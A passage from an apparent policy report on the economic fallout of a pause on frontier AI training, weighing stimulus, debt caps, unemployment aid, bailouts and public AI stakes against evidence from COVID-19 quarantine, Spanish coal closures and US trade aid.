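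The Fed was still tightening in the autumn of 2026, so it has more room to cut rates than it would if they were near zero, but it might hesitate if inflation is still its main worry. A pause would relieve some price pressures, since data centre developers would compete less for electricians and memory chips, but it would not lower the price of oil.

Emergency lending deals with the separate danger that lenders who lose money on data centres will stop lending to everyone else. Banks can already borrow from the Fed against good collateral. In a crisis the Fed can also lend more widely, though the Treasury secretary must approve and the law forbids a programme designed for a single failing company. Announcing an emergency programme can help before the Fed spends anything. In March 2020 the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds, and companies' borrowing costs fell well before it bought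 any.

Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI firms, related technology companies or the financial firms that lent to them. But the Fed could make emergency loans without rescuing any of these. It could lend against the debts of sound companies outside AI, such as a supermarket chain that couldn't renew its loans because its bank was in trouble, and let data centre owners take their losses.

### Limits on AI debt before a pause

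A regulator could reduce the risk of a credit crisis by capping how much AI debt a bank or insurer can hold relative to its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of capital, and a pause makes data centre loans lose 40% of their value. If the bank holds $10 billion of these loans, it loses 4% of its capital and can carry on much as before, but if it holds $50 billion, it loses 20% and will probably lend less to everyone.

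Reducing banks' exposure to AI loans works only if regulators act early. A bank that has to get rid of AI loans during a pause would have to sell them cheaply or refuse to renew them, which would spread the losses faster.

Regulators also need to know where the debt is, but much of it is hard to see. Ramzanali reports that technology companies have kept at least $120 billion of data centre debt off their books by placing it in separate legal entities. Meta financed a $27 billion site in Louisiana this way. The money often comes from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system but raise some of their capital from insurers, pension funds and banks. A cap that counted only direct loans would therefore miss part of an insurer's exposure.

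He proposes that Congress require more disclosure. It would ban large debt deals that don't reveal the true source of the capital, stop public companies from leaving shifted debt out of their financial reports, and require developers to publish all data centre financing. A cap would be a separate measure, but it would be very hard to enforce without this disclosure.

He would also ban "circular" investments if they helped cause a crash. These are deals in which a supplier such as Nvidia buys a stake in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. Waiting for evidence makes sense in a plan for reform after a crash, but a government planning to order a pause would need to know beforehand how far one company's losses could spread to the others.

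Limits on debt would make data centres more expensive to finance, so they would slow the boom a little even without a pause. AI companies would object for that reason, but a smaller boom would also mean smaller losses if a pause came. The greater difficulty is that lending might move from banks to private funds that regulators watch less closely.

### Work for builders and engineers

Data centre construction would be about $34 billion a year today at the 0.1% of GDP that Bivens gave. Even if its share has doubled since then, a public building programme of less than $70 billion a year could replace all of that spending.

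Housing is an obvious candidate. *How Should Progressives Respond to the Next Recession?* (Khan 2025), written for the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, recommends that the government build public housing during a recession instead of only encouraging private developers. A public developer could charge lower rents because it would not need to earn a commercial profit. Khan also recommends a training programme for the building trades, which have an estimated shortage of at least 500,000 workers. With a shortage that large, many data centre electricians might soon find work without any public programme, at least where people were still building houses.

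Public projects usually start slowly because governments have to choose sites, obtain permits and hire contractors. A government that expected to order a pause could do the first two beforehand. It would also need to choose projects near the sites abandoned because of the pause, or pay workers to move.

Software engineers would need different work. Ramzanali proposes a "Digital Works Progress Administration", named after the agency that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. It would match laid-off software developers and designers with federal, state, local and tribal governments that need their skills, and many could do the work from home. But he had in mind mass unemployment among office workers, perhaps worse than in 1933. The original agency's first appropriation equalled about 6.7% of GDP, or about $2.3 trillion in today's economy, which is more than the estimates for a pause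 would justify. A program that hired 200,000 people at $100,000 each would cost $20 billion a year.

Edwards suggests the simpler measure of letting unemployed workers choose a public job instead of benefits, perhaps through an expanded AmeriCorps, the US national service programme. Once a pause began, the government could also employ AI researchers to test existing models and work on safety, which would help make use of the extra time.

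Idle data centres could also be put to public use. Ramzanali wants public bodies, such as the national laboratories, to buy sites from bankrupt owners and offer cheap computing for research. That would keep some technicians employed and support work on medicines or weather forecasts, which companies might drop to save money. The purchases wouldn't help lenders much, since he wants the government to buy at very low prices. The pause would have to cover public data centres too, because otherwise the government might run the training it had forbidden.

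### How much stimulus would it take?

Emergency stimulus is extra public spending, or a temporary tax cut, that replaces some of the spending that households and firms have stopped doing. In the IMF's scenario, US output is 1.5% below its baseline. With GDP at about $34 trillion, the gap is

$34 trillion × 0.015 = $510 billion.

How much the government must spend to fill it depends on the multiplier. If each dollar of stimulus adds 80 cents to output, because people save some of the money or spend it on imports, the cost is

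$510 billion ÷ 0.8 = about $640 billion, or 1.9% of GDP.

The multiplier is uncertain, and it makes a large difference.

| Output added by each dollar | Stimulus needed to fill the gap | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $1,020 billion | 3.0% |
| $0.80 | $640 billion | 1.9% |
| $1.20 | $425 billion | 1.3% |

Congress has spent more than $640 billion to soften a downturn before. The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009 provided about $831 billion over ten years, according to Khan, which was nearly 6% of one year's GDP at the time. Two of the pandemic laws, the CARES Act and the American Rescue Plan, provided about $4.1 trillion. The $640 billion would be less than a sixth of that pandemic sum, but the government would have to spend it within about a year, much faster than it spent most of the 2009 money.

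Measures to soften the downturn probably wouldn't need to replace the whole loss. Replacing a third of it would cost about $210 billion and leave annual growth at about 1.3%, compared with 2.3% in the baseline. That would be a weak year, but a recession would be less likely.

The form of the stimulus matters as well as its size. Khan argues that tax cuts do less for the economy than direct spending, and criticises the 2009 stimulus law for putting about 35% of its money into tax relief. Payments to people on low incomes could replace wealthy shareholders' lost spending fairly cheaply, because people on low incomes usually spend more of each extra dollar.

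Aid to states may be especially useful after a pause. Most states have to balance their budgets, so when tax revenue falls they cut services or raise taxes, which deepens the downturn. The 2009 law included about $144 billion for state and local governments, which Khan says was too little to prevent deep cuts. A pause that mainly hurt technology shares would hit California particularly hard because it relies heavily on income tax from investors and well-paid technology workers.

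### Inflation, debt and delay

Khan would rather spend too much than too little. In 2009 the Obama administration assumed it could ask Congress for more money if the first package proved too small, but Congress had lost interest by the time the package fell short. The Fed also finds it easier to cool an overheating economy than to revive a weak one. On this view, Congress should approve a large sum at the start and let the Fed deal with any inflation.

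The pandemic shows the risk of overspending. Khan cites estimates that supply shocks caused roughly a third of the inflation that followed and demand caused much of the rest, although other researchers blame companies for raising their profit margins. Overspending is more likely in a pause than in an ordinary recession because forecasters disagree so widely about the damage. If Congress spent $640 billion and the loss was only 0.3% of GDP, as Capital Economics expects from a pullback in AI investment, filling the gap would take about $130 billion. The other $510 billion would add to demand in an economy that hardly needed it, and the Fed might have to raise interest rates, which would hurt house building and share prices.

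Automatic triggers would address both worries. Congress would vote once, before the pause, and spending would rise only in line with unemployment. Khan suggests a similar approach for targeted programmes, with thresholds that allow more spending when conditions are worse.

The debt from a single package would be manageable. At 5% interest, borrowing $640 billion costs $32 billion a year, or about 0.1% of GDP. The harder problem is that investors might demand higher interest from the US government during the same crisis, as they do in the most severe part of the IMF's scenario.

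Some proposals for helping people who lose jobs to AI also rely on money that a pause would reduce. Amodei thinks that productivity gains from AI would probably offset the cost of wage insurance and similar policies, and that taxes on relevant companies could pay for income support if needed. During a pause, those gains would come more slowly and AI companies would earn less, so the government would have to borrow more or tax something else. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, who studied how different AI futures would affect federal debt, conclude that policies that work well in many scenarios would be especially valuable. Better unemployment insurance is one such policy, since it would help after a pause, a crash or a wave of automation. A large fund that could be used only in a pause would be harder to justify.

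Congress can act quickly when it is frightened enough. It passed the CARES Act two weeks after Trump declared a national emergency in March 2020. But the recession that began in December 2007 had already lasted 14 months when Barack Obama signed the main stimulus law. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI can change beyond recognition.

If Congress ordered the pause, it could avoid any delay by putting the benefits and the stimulus in the same bill. A combined bill might attract members worried about jobs, though it could also lose those who would accept a pause but not another large spending programme. If a president ordered the pause alone, as Bannon has urged Trump to do, training could stop months before Congress agreed on any help. Until then, the country would have to rely on the Fed and existing benefits.

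## Has compensation made people accept costly precautions before?

No government has paused frontier AI and compensated the people who lost money as a result. The closest evidence comes from other policies that imposed losses on some people for a wider benefit. Compensation seems to have made people more willing to accept quarantine during COVID-19, the closure of Spain's coal mines and the opening of markets to foreign trade, but it is less clear how much more willing. The largest estimates come from asking people what they would do, while the best estimate from real votes is just under two percentage points.

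### Quarantine with and without pay

*Income assurances are a crucial factor in determining public compliance with self-isolation* (Bodas and Peleg, 2020) surveyed 563 Israeli adults from an online panel in the last week of February 2020, when Israel had five confirmed cases of COVID-19. Of these respondents, 94% said they would stay in quarantine if a medical official told them to and the state replaced their lost wages, and just under 57% said they would if the state did not replace their wages.

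By the third week of March, Israel had 677 confirmed cases and about 60,000 people in quarantine. Bodas and Peleg put both questions to a new sample of 511 adults, and a larger share than before said they would accept quarantine without pay. *Public conformism with health regulation is crumbling* (Bodas, Wine and Peleg, 2023) extends the surveys to January 2022, during the country's fifth wave of infections. The last two columns of the table give the share of people who answered "a lot" or "very much".

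| Survey | Would isolate with pay | Would isolate without pay | Difference | Trusted health instructions | Worried about COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 94% | 57% | 37 points | 53% | 50% |
| March 2020 | 95.5% | 71.4% | 24 points | 75% | 67% |
| January 2022 | 81% | 38% | 43 points | 25% | 42% |

Compensation made the least difference to people's willingness to quarantine in March 2020, when they were most worried and most trusting. Frightened people apparently need less money to stay at home, and fear kept many out of shops in 2020 regardless of the rules. But compensation did not fully make up for lost trust. By January 2022, nearly a fifth of Israelis would not commit to quarantine even with pay, and 29% flatly refused to isolate without it. Trust in the health rules was the main predictor of who would comply without pay.

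People who had already been through quarantine were also less willing to accept it again without pay. If the same is true of other precautions, a government might find it harder to extend one than to start it.

These surveys probably overstate the effect of pay. People can tell a pollster they would stay at home without having to do it. The question about unpaid quarantine always came second, which drew attention to the missing money. In the two 2020 surveys, 37% of people in work would not commit to isolating without compensation, but neither would 20% of unemployed people, who had no wages to lose, so lost wages can't explain all of the hesitation. Most of the people who wavered in February 2020 became undecided (roughly a third of the sample), and only about 11% said no.

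A real scheme may also reach far fewer people than a hypothetical one. In the Israeli surveys, everyone could assume they would be paid. Britain offered £500 to some workers who had to isolate, but the payments covered only about one worker in eight, according to the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards. Few people seemed to be isolating when they should, and the foundation thought lost income was a key reason. It criticised the scheme's narrow eligibility rules, complexity and small payments.

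### Spain's coal agreement

Evidence on how people vote is harder to find, because governments rarely announce a painful policy and its compensation together just before an election. Spain did so in 2018 and 2019. Its coal industry was already small and shrinking, with fewer than 1,700 workers, and depended on state subsidies. A 2010 EU decision let Spain keep paying those subsidies only if uncompetitive mines closed by the end of 2018.

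Spain's Socialist government took office in June 2018 and spent six weeks negotiating a Just Transition Agreement with unions, mining companies and provincial governments. They agreed to close 28 mines in three provinces by the end of 2019 and to spend €250 million on the affected areas by 2027. Miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger miners would get €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year worked, and retraining. The towns would get money for new businesses and for repairing the landscape.

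The agreement became law in January 2019, and a week later the prime minister called an election for April. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) uses that election to measure how voters reacted to the agreement. It compares 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same provinces, using results from five elections since 2008. The paper uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the Socialist vote elsewhere from the change in the mining areas. This removes any swing that the whole region shared.

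Compared with the average of the four earlier elections, the Socialists' share of the vote rose by 1.69 points in mining areas and fell by 0.13 points in the others:

1.69 − (−0.13) = 1.82 percentage points.

The standard error is 0.66 points, so the true effect is plausibly between about 0.5 and 3.1 points. The result held when the comparison group was every other municipality in Spain. The gain shrank slightly with distance from the nearest mine, as one would expect if the agreement caused it.

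Governments usually lose votes when local jobs disappear, so the 1.8-point gain may understate how much the agreement helped the Socialists. Bolet and colleagues cite a study by Rickard in which governing parties lost 1.6 points in Spanish municipalities where a company had moved work abroad. If the Socialists would have lost as much by closing the mines without compensation, the agreement improved their result by about 3.4 points. That is a guess, since nobody could observe the same towns losing their mines without an agreement.

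The voters were also rewarding the party for a promise, because in April 2019 the deadline for closing the mines was still months away and most of the money was due over the following eight years. Voters who supported the deal in 2019 could have turned against the party later if the new jobs had not come.

It is less clear which part of the agreement won the votes. The Socialists did not gain most where most miners lived, as they should have if the payments to miners had won people over. They gained about 1.8 points more in Asturias than in León and Teruel. Mining unions are stronger in Asturias and had held local meetings to explain the deal, so Bolet and colleagues think the unions persuaded people. This evidence is suggestive, but it compares one province with two others, and Asturias may differ in other ways.

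It is unclear from surveys which kind of compensation people prefer. Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley surveyed coal regions in the United States and India, and told EGAP, a network of political scientists, that residents strongly favoured direct payments to threatened workers (*Priority Theme Spotlight*). But Bolet and colleagues cite the same researchers as finding that people prefer spending that helps the whole community. The Spanish agreement included both, so its negotiators didn't have to choose.

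Spain largely stopped burning coal afterwards. Coal's share of the country's electricity fell from 14.3% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*. The agreement covered mines rather than power stations, so it accounts for little of this decline, but no local revolt stopped the change.

### Would people believe the promise?

Compensation can win support in advance only if people expect to receive it. In *Asking People, Communities, and Companies*, a chapter of their book *Uncertain Futures*, the political scientists Gazmararian and Tingley tested whether Americans expect to. They drew on eight national surveys, questioned local officials, and set up booths at county fairs in a coal and gas region around south-west Pennsylvania.

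In an August 2022 survey, 3,018 people were asked to imagine that the federal government had promised to invest in their area for ten years. Only 29% felt certain the investment would continue. The other 71% expected a cut or were less than certain, so not all of them necessarily expected the government to break its promise. But in another survey, just 11% said the government had always kept its economic promises to their area, and 38% said it rarely had.

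They also found that about 70% of Americans expected workers who lost their jobs in an economic transition to get little or no government help, and it made no difference whether the cause was new technology or government policy. Most Americans would therefore initially doubt a senator who promised generous benefits for workers hurt by a pause.

Trust in the federal government was the best predictor of whether people thought it would keep a promise, ahead of party loyalty and concern about the climate. One Republican official in Indiana wrote, "Decisions shouldn't be made based on promises." Many local officials blamed elections for making promises unreliable, because each new administration tends to undo the last one's work. Barack Obama announced limits on carbon from power stations in August 2015, and Donald Trump began scrapping them less than two years later.

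The problem should be smaller for a short pause. Ten years covers at least two presidential elections, and rebuilding a local economy takes steady spending throughout. A two-year pause could begin and end within one presidential term, though an open-ended pause would bring the problem back. In a short pause, a laid-off electrician would need a weekly payment that starts at once. Unemployment insurance has an advantage over any new fund because people already know someone who has drawn it.

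In related research on fossil fuel communities, Tingley and Gazmararian found that governments can also reduce these doubts by designing transition aid well. Spain put its agreement into law before the election, after unions that local people trusted had negotiated the terms. An American president who ordered a pause without Congress, and promised to ask it for the money later, would offer much less assurance.

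### Free trade, and American aid that lapsed

Foreign trade is the longest-running test of compensation. When a country lowers its barriers to imports, most people gain a little from cheaper goods, while some lose their jobs to foreign competitors. Political scientists use the term "embedded liberalism" for the bargain in which governments open their markets but protect workers from the worst effects. A pause would need a similar bargain, with safety as the benefit instead of cheaper goods.

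Rodrik (1998) found in *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* that countries that trade more tend to have larger governments, among both rich and poor countries. He suggested that public spending acts as insurance. In an earlier version of the paper, more trade was linked to larger government mainly in countries that faced unstable export and import prices or depended on a few exports, where people would most want insurance.

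But the pattern has other explanations. Alesina and Wacziarg (1997), in *Openness, Country Size and the Government*, showed that small countries trade more and have larger public sectors for their size. A small country has to import what it can't make and spread the cost of a parliament or an army over fewer people, so its size could explain both. *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size* (2019) argues that trade goes with larger government only in democracies, where voters can demand protection, and only if export prices are volatile. This is closer to Rodrik's account. Even if he is right, a correlation between countries can't show that the spending changed anyone's mind about trade.

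Hays, Ehrlich and Peinhardt (2005), in *Government Spending and Public Support for Trade in the OECD*, looked at public opinion directly and found that government programmes to protect people harmed by imports reduced opposition to free trade in rich countries. This is the closest parallel to the claim that resilience measures would make a pause more acceptable, because it concerns the general safety net as well as special payments to a few people who lose out. But countries with good safety nets differ from others in many ways, and their citizens had lived with both the safety net and the trade for years.

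The best American evidence on votes comes from Margalit (2011), who used eight years of records on job losses at individual plants. Voters punished presidents more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. According to Bolet and colleagues, each extra percentage point in the share of layoffs due to trade reduced the incumbent's vote share in a county by 0.15 points. Between 2000 and 2004, the penalty was smaller where the government had approved more of the harmed workers for special training and income support.

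So compensation reduced the political damage but did not remove it. The reduction may also have had other causes, since workers may have been more likely to get approval in places with strong unions or active local officials, and those could also have affected the vote.

Margalit studied aid from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme that kept many workers out by requiring proof that trade was to blame. Those who qualified, however, could receive up to 130 weeks of income support, as well as training and help with moving. The programme has served more than five million people since 1974, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025).

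Congress never made the programme permanent. It last renewed the aid in 2015, together with the president's authority to negotiate trade deals that Congress can't amend. That authority expired in July 2021 (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and the aid became more limited at about the same time. The programme closed to new applicants on 1 July 2022, but the trade agreements that had led to job losses stayed in force.

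The government had already approved about 1,925 Electrolux employees in Tennessee, but they still had their jobs when the programme closed, so they could claim nothing when they lost them later. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering some 192,000 workers were waiting for investigations the department had no power to start. Funding fell from $466 million in 2023 to $29 million in 2024, and the administration asked for about the same amount for 2027 (U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*). The *TAA Modernization Act*, a bill drafted in March 2026, would bring the programme back.

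Anyone who remembers this could reasonably doubt that Congress would keep paying people hurt by a pause. Workers who lost their jobs to trade mostly lacked the power to make Congress renew the aid, and once a trade deal had passed, its supporters no longer needed those workers' consent.

### How much of this applies to an AI pause?

In all these cases, compensation did more to make people accept precautions when they knew about it beforehand, trusted whoever had promised it and could tell that it covered them. Compensation for an AI pause would only partly meet these conditions.

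| Condition | COVID-19 quarantine | Spanish coal | American trade aid | AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed beforehand | Yes in the survey questions | Yes, six months before the election | The programme existed, but each group had to apply | Only if Congress acts before or with the pause |
| Credible payer | Less so as trust fell | Yes, with unions to vouch for it | No, Congress let it lapse | Doubtful for any long promise |
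| Identifiable losers | Anyone told to isolate | 1,677 workers and their towns | Only after an investigation | Clear for builders, much less so for others |

The biggest difference between closing coal mines and pausing AI is who loses. A coal miner knows that the mine has closed and why. After a pause, an electrician sent home from a data centre site might also know the cause, but a shop assistant laid off because customers had lost money on shares would not. General unemployment insurance would cover both workers, but shareholders and lenders would bear most of the losses.

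The Spanish agreement gives a rough idea of what it might cost to treat workers generously. Its €250 million comes to about €149,000 for each of the 1,677 workers, although much of the money went to the towns. The IMF's scenario for the end of the AI boom implied about 1.3 million more Americans out of work. At the Spanish rate, the bill would be

1.3 million × €149,000 = about €194 billion,

or €24 billion a year if the government spread it over eight years as Spain did. That is well under 1% of a year's GDP in total, and most of these workers would need far less than a miner whose whole industry was closing for good.

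Shareholders would be harder to compensate. In McCluskey's model of a two-year pause, the S&P 500 initially loses $20 trillion in value. Repaying even a tenth of that would cost $2 trillion, about three times the stimulus needed to replace all the lost output in the IMF's scenario, and the money would go mostly to wealthy people who had chosen to take the risk. So a government could realistically compensate the people who most resemble Spain's miners, but not the investors and companies with the most money to spend on opposing a pause.

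AI companies are also in a much stronger position than Spain's coal companies were. The mines were losing money, and the EU was pressing Spain to end their subsidies, so the owners and unions had good reason to take what the government offered. Bolet and colleagues expect similar deals to work best when an industry already has poor prospects and a left-wing party with close ties to the unions is in power. They name the United States as a country where such ties are weak. A company that expects to earn billions from its next model would give up far more than it could hope to get in return.

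Compensation might still persuade construction workers to accept a pause. Most software engineers have no union, but electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers have established unions that a government could negotiate with, as Spain did with the miners. A union that had secured a year's pay and first claim on public building work could explain the terms to its members more convincingly than a senator could.

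The visibility of the danger also matters. During an epidemic people can see hospitals fill, while most people have only read about loss of control. The Israeli surveys suggest that compensation could still help with a pause, because pay made more difference in February 2020, when the country had five cases, than a month later, when people were more afraid. Someone who half believes a warning may accept it if doing so costs nothing, but refuse if it means losing a month's wages.

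However, nearly everyone in Israel accepted that a medical official could reasonably ask them to isolate, so cost was the only obstacle. There is no such agreement on AI, so compensation would probably persuade fewer people. In Israel, too, some people refused to isolate even when paid once trust had fallen.

The comparison with an AI pause is weaker still because foreign rivals might not pause. A person with COVID-19 who stays at home protects their neighbours even if people in other countries ignore the rules. Spain could close its mines without worrying that China would gain a military advantage by keeping its own open. Trade agreements at least bind both sides. These cases are therefore better evidence about an international pause, or one that the public believes rivals will match.

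Compensation is also easier to fund for trade than it would be for a pause. Cheaper imports make most people richer, so a government can tax some of the gains to pay those who lose. A successful pause would prevent a disaster but bring in no revenue. Governments had the same problem during the pandemic and borrowed the money. They could do so again, but voters might be less willing to support borrowing for a danger they had never experienced.

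Lawmakers can do more about the payer's credibility than about the other conditions. Trade aid ended unless Congress voted to renew it, while the trade deals continued without a vote. Benefits tied to a pause could instead continue for as long as training stayed restricted, unless Congress passed a new law to stop them. A stricter law would lift the pause if the payments stopped. That would give safety campaigners a strong reason to defend electricians' benefits, but it would also let opponents end the pause by stopping the payments in a budget dispute, without voting on AI.

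## Could softening the downturn make a pause less likely?

Softening the downturn could make a pause less likely if the help went to AI companies and their lenders, or if it gave voters an income that grew with AI. Ordinary unemployment insurance is much less likely to have this effect. Softening the downturn could backfire in four ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| How cushioning could backfire | Evidence so far |
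|---|---|
| Companies and lenders expect a rescue, so they borrow and build more | Good evidence from mortgage finance, none yet for AI |
| Workers who feel insured against AI stop wanting a pause | Indirect, from foreign trade |
| Voters who receive money from AI profits oppose a pause | A disputed comparison with Norwegian oil |
| A government that can absorb a crash lets the race run | Conjecture |

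### Expected rescues and AI debt

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Lenders normally charge a data centre developer extra interest for the chance that they won't get their money back. Suppose a lender sees a 10% chance each year of a pause that would destroy 40% of a loan's value. It needs about 4 percentage points of extra interest to cover that risk:

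0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04.

If the lender expects the government to absorb half the loss, it needs to charge only 2 points for the risk, and the developer saves $200 million a year on a $10 billion loan. More data centres then look profitable. A government that later wanted a pause would face more debt and more half-finished buildings, partly because lenders had expected it to absorb losses.

Investors don't need a written promise to expect a government rescue. Before 2008, they lent to the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at rates only slightly higher than the Treasury paid, although the law gave them no guarantee. The government then rescued both companies.

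OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, hinted at something similar in November 2025 when she suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure, though she retreated after a public outcry. Officials said there were no plans for one, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). But Leicht observes in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI had made so many deals across the economy that its failure was beginning to feel unthinkable. Nobody has shown that hopes of a rescue have made AI borrowing cheaper. The record cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt in November suggests that some lenders aren't counting on one.

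AI companies would have a better claim to a rescue after a pause than after a crash. Companies seeking bailouts often argue that they are financially sound but short of cash, or that they are innocent victims of outside events, according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. The institute, which campaigns against monopolies, finds these arguments weak for an industry that has overspent. After a pause, though, a data centre owner could truthfully say that the government had caused the loss. Congress could answer that the industry's leaders had warned of the danger, but its position would be stronger if the pause law ruled out compensation for investors from the start.

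### Letting companies fail while protecting households

In *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) describes how a government could do this after a crash. He would send AI companies that can't pay their debts into bankruptcy. Their shareholders would lose everything, but any useful parts of the business would keep running. Regulators would take over failed banks, remove the managers and give depositors access to their money as usual. If an insurer had lent its customers' retirement money to AI companies, the insurer would fail too, and the federal government would make sure that most annuities were paid in full.

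Baker would not compensate people whose retirement accounts fell with the market, because they had been happy to keep the earlier gains. He would instead run large public deficits to replace the lost demand. He estimates that a crash could destroy $30–40 trillion of share wealth and, if people spend 3 cents less a year for each dollar they lose, cut annual consumption by $900 billion to $1.2 trillion, or 2.6–3.5% of GDP. This is well above the estimates for a pause because he assumes that the whole market could return to its historic price-to-earnings ratio.

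Baker argues that bailouts are unfair and unnecessary, not that they encourage risk. He thinks enough public spending would have prevented another Great Depression, though officials said in 2008 that only rescuing the banks could. But his plan would also limit moral hazard, since the people who made the bets would lose their money.

Letting AI companies fail would also put fairly few of their own employees out of work. Nvidia and Alphabet together employ about 230,000 people, fewer than General Motors did in 2008, and CoreWeave employs 2,200, according to the Open Markets Institute. These companies also don't hold the money households use to pay their bills, so an ordinary bankruptcy would do less damage to the rest of the economy than a bank's would.

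Some supporters of a pause already back this approach. On 29 October 2026 Greg Casar, co-author of the pause bill, and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, introduced a resolution against AI bailouts. Casar (2026) argues that rescues without accountability create "incentives for excessive risk-taking". The sponsors want to spend money on jobs, unemployment insurance, food and housing instead of on bailouts, and the Future of Life Institute endorsed their resolution, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). Unlike Baker, the sponsors would also protect pension and retirement funds.

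In practice, it is hard to protect payments without also protecting investors. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, regulators guaranteed every deposit, although nearly 90% of the money was above the insured limit of $250,000 per account. This protected start-ups' payrolls, but it also protected rich depositors who had ignored the limit. A rule against rescues can also be too strict. Casar opposes special help to rescue "financial firms with exposure" to AI, a description that probably fits every large bank. Read broadly, this would stop the Fed from lending to a sound bank during a panic, which would hurt households.

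The resolution would not bind anyone even if the House passed it. Democrats won both chambers in November but would have to reintroduce it in January (Manríquez, 2026, *‘Let Them Fail’: Democratic House Inherits No-Bailout Line Around Big AI*). The Fed and the Treasury could use their existing emergency powers without a new vote of Congress.

Help for households would be harder to arrange. In the November conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, Krugman predicted that if the boom ended within two years there would be no fiscal response, because the White House and Congress couldn't agree on one. Furman wouldn't predict what Trump would do, but recalled that Trump had acted aggressively during COVID-19 and thought he might want to sign stimulus cheques. Bernstein pointed out that the deficit was already above 6% of GDP, according to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal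 what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026).

If Krugman is right, the most likely outcome is nearly the reverse of Baker's plan: officials could rescue lenders overnight while Congress argued about unemployment benefits. The expectation of a rescue would have made the boom bigger, and workers would still have no protection when it ended. Passing the household measures first would make it easier for a later government to refuse to rescue the companies, because it could no longer claim that a rescue was the only way to help everyone else.

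### Fear for jobs as a reason to pause

McCluskey expects voters who fear losing their jobs to AI to push hard for a pause. If the government insured workers against that loss, some of the pressure might disappear.

Hays and colleagues found that protecting workers reduced opposition to free trade, which gives this worry some support. Continuing to develop AI is more like opening a market than pausing is, since many people gain from it and some lose their jobs. Compensation could therefore persuade workers to accept continued development.

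Ordinary unemployment insurance would probably weaken support for a pause only slightly. At half pay for 26 weeks, an office worker earning $80,000 would get $20,000, and many states pay less. That would help with the rent but would hardly reassure someone who thought their whole occupation was about to disappear. A permanent income for everyone would reassure people more, so it might weaken support more.

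Fear for jobs is also an unreliable source of support for a pause on training. Employers could keep replacing staff with existing models, so a worried worker might prefer a limit on automation. If the pause caused a recession, the same fear could lead workers to oppose it. Furman told Krugman and Bernstein that his deepest fear was a recession in which companies laid people off because of AI and never rehired them. Workers without insurance would have good reason to blame the pause for such a recession.

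So better unemployment insurance might reduce support for a pause before it began but help maintain support once it was under way. A pollster could test the first effect by telling half the people in a survey that the government would support anyone replaced by AI, then asking everyone whether they wanted a pause. Until someone does this, withholding insurance to keep workers worried would risk their incomes on an untested effect, and it would work only if their fear led them to support a pause rather than some other policy.

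### Dividends from AI

Public stakes in AI companies could create a more lasting obstacle. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders proposed a fund that would take half the stock of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual revenue. His office values the fund at about $7 trillion. The fund would pay Americans an annual dividend and provide money for housing, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

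Support for a public stake in AI companies extends well beyond the left. OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in April, and in July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had floated giving the government 5% of the company. According to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), Trump said in October that he "might" take a stake, although Sam Altman had reportedly denied OpenAI's plan in private. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey in which more than two-thirds of respondents supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund.

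Sanders has promised that as AI companies grow, "the benefits to the American people will grow along with it", as Fortune (2026) quotes him. The reverse would also be true. An annual payment of 5%, the figure Cameron attributes to Sanders, would come to about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans:

$7 trillion × 0.05 ÷ 340 million = about $1,030.

McCluskey's estimates of share prices and revenue a year into a pause give a rough idea of how much people would lose.

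| Source of the payment | Before the pause | A year into the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Fund that falls as much as frontier AI labs | $1,030 | $370 |
| Fund that falls as much as hyperscalers | $1,030 | $780 |
| Tax on AI revenue | $1,030 | $1,010 |
| Fund holding only companies outside AI | $1,030 | $1,020 |

If the payment came from a fund of AI shares, a pause would cost a family of four between about $1,000 and $2,600 a year, and every member of Congress would hear complaints from constituents. A tax on AI revenue would protect the payment better because customers could keep using existing models, though people would miss out on increases they might otherwise have received. The table includes the tax only for comparison, since raising that much would take about 38% of AI revenue.

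Several writers argue that owning part of an AI company would give the government itself a financial interest in the company's success. *The Shareholder's Brake*, a July 2026 essay from the newsletter Scenarica, warns that once the Treasury owns part of an AI lab, "every safety brake" reduces the value of a public asset. OpenAI's proposed 5% stake would have been worth $42.6 billion, so a delay that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the public about $4.3 billion. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never failed. That incentive could also strengthen investors' hopes of a rescue.

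In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that the Norwegian government's financial dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. But Norway has taxed carbon from its offshore oil industry since 1991, so public ownership doesn't rule out costly regulation. It is also hard to know what Norway would have done without such a fund, since oil would still have provided jobs and tax revenue.

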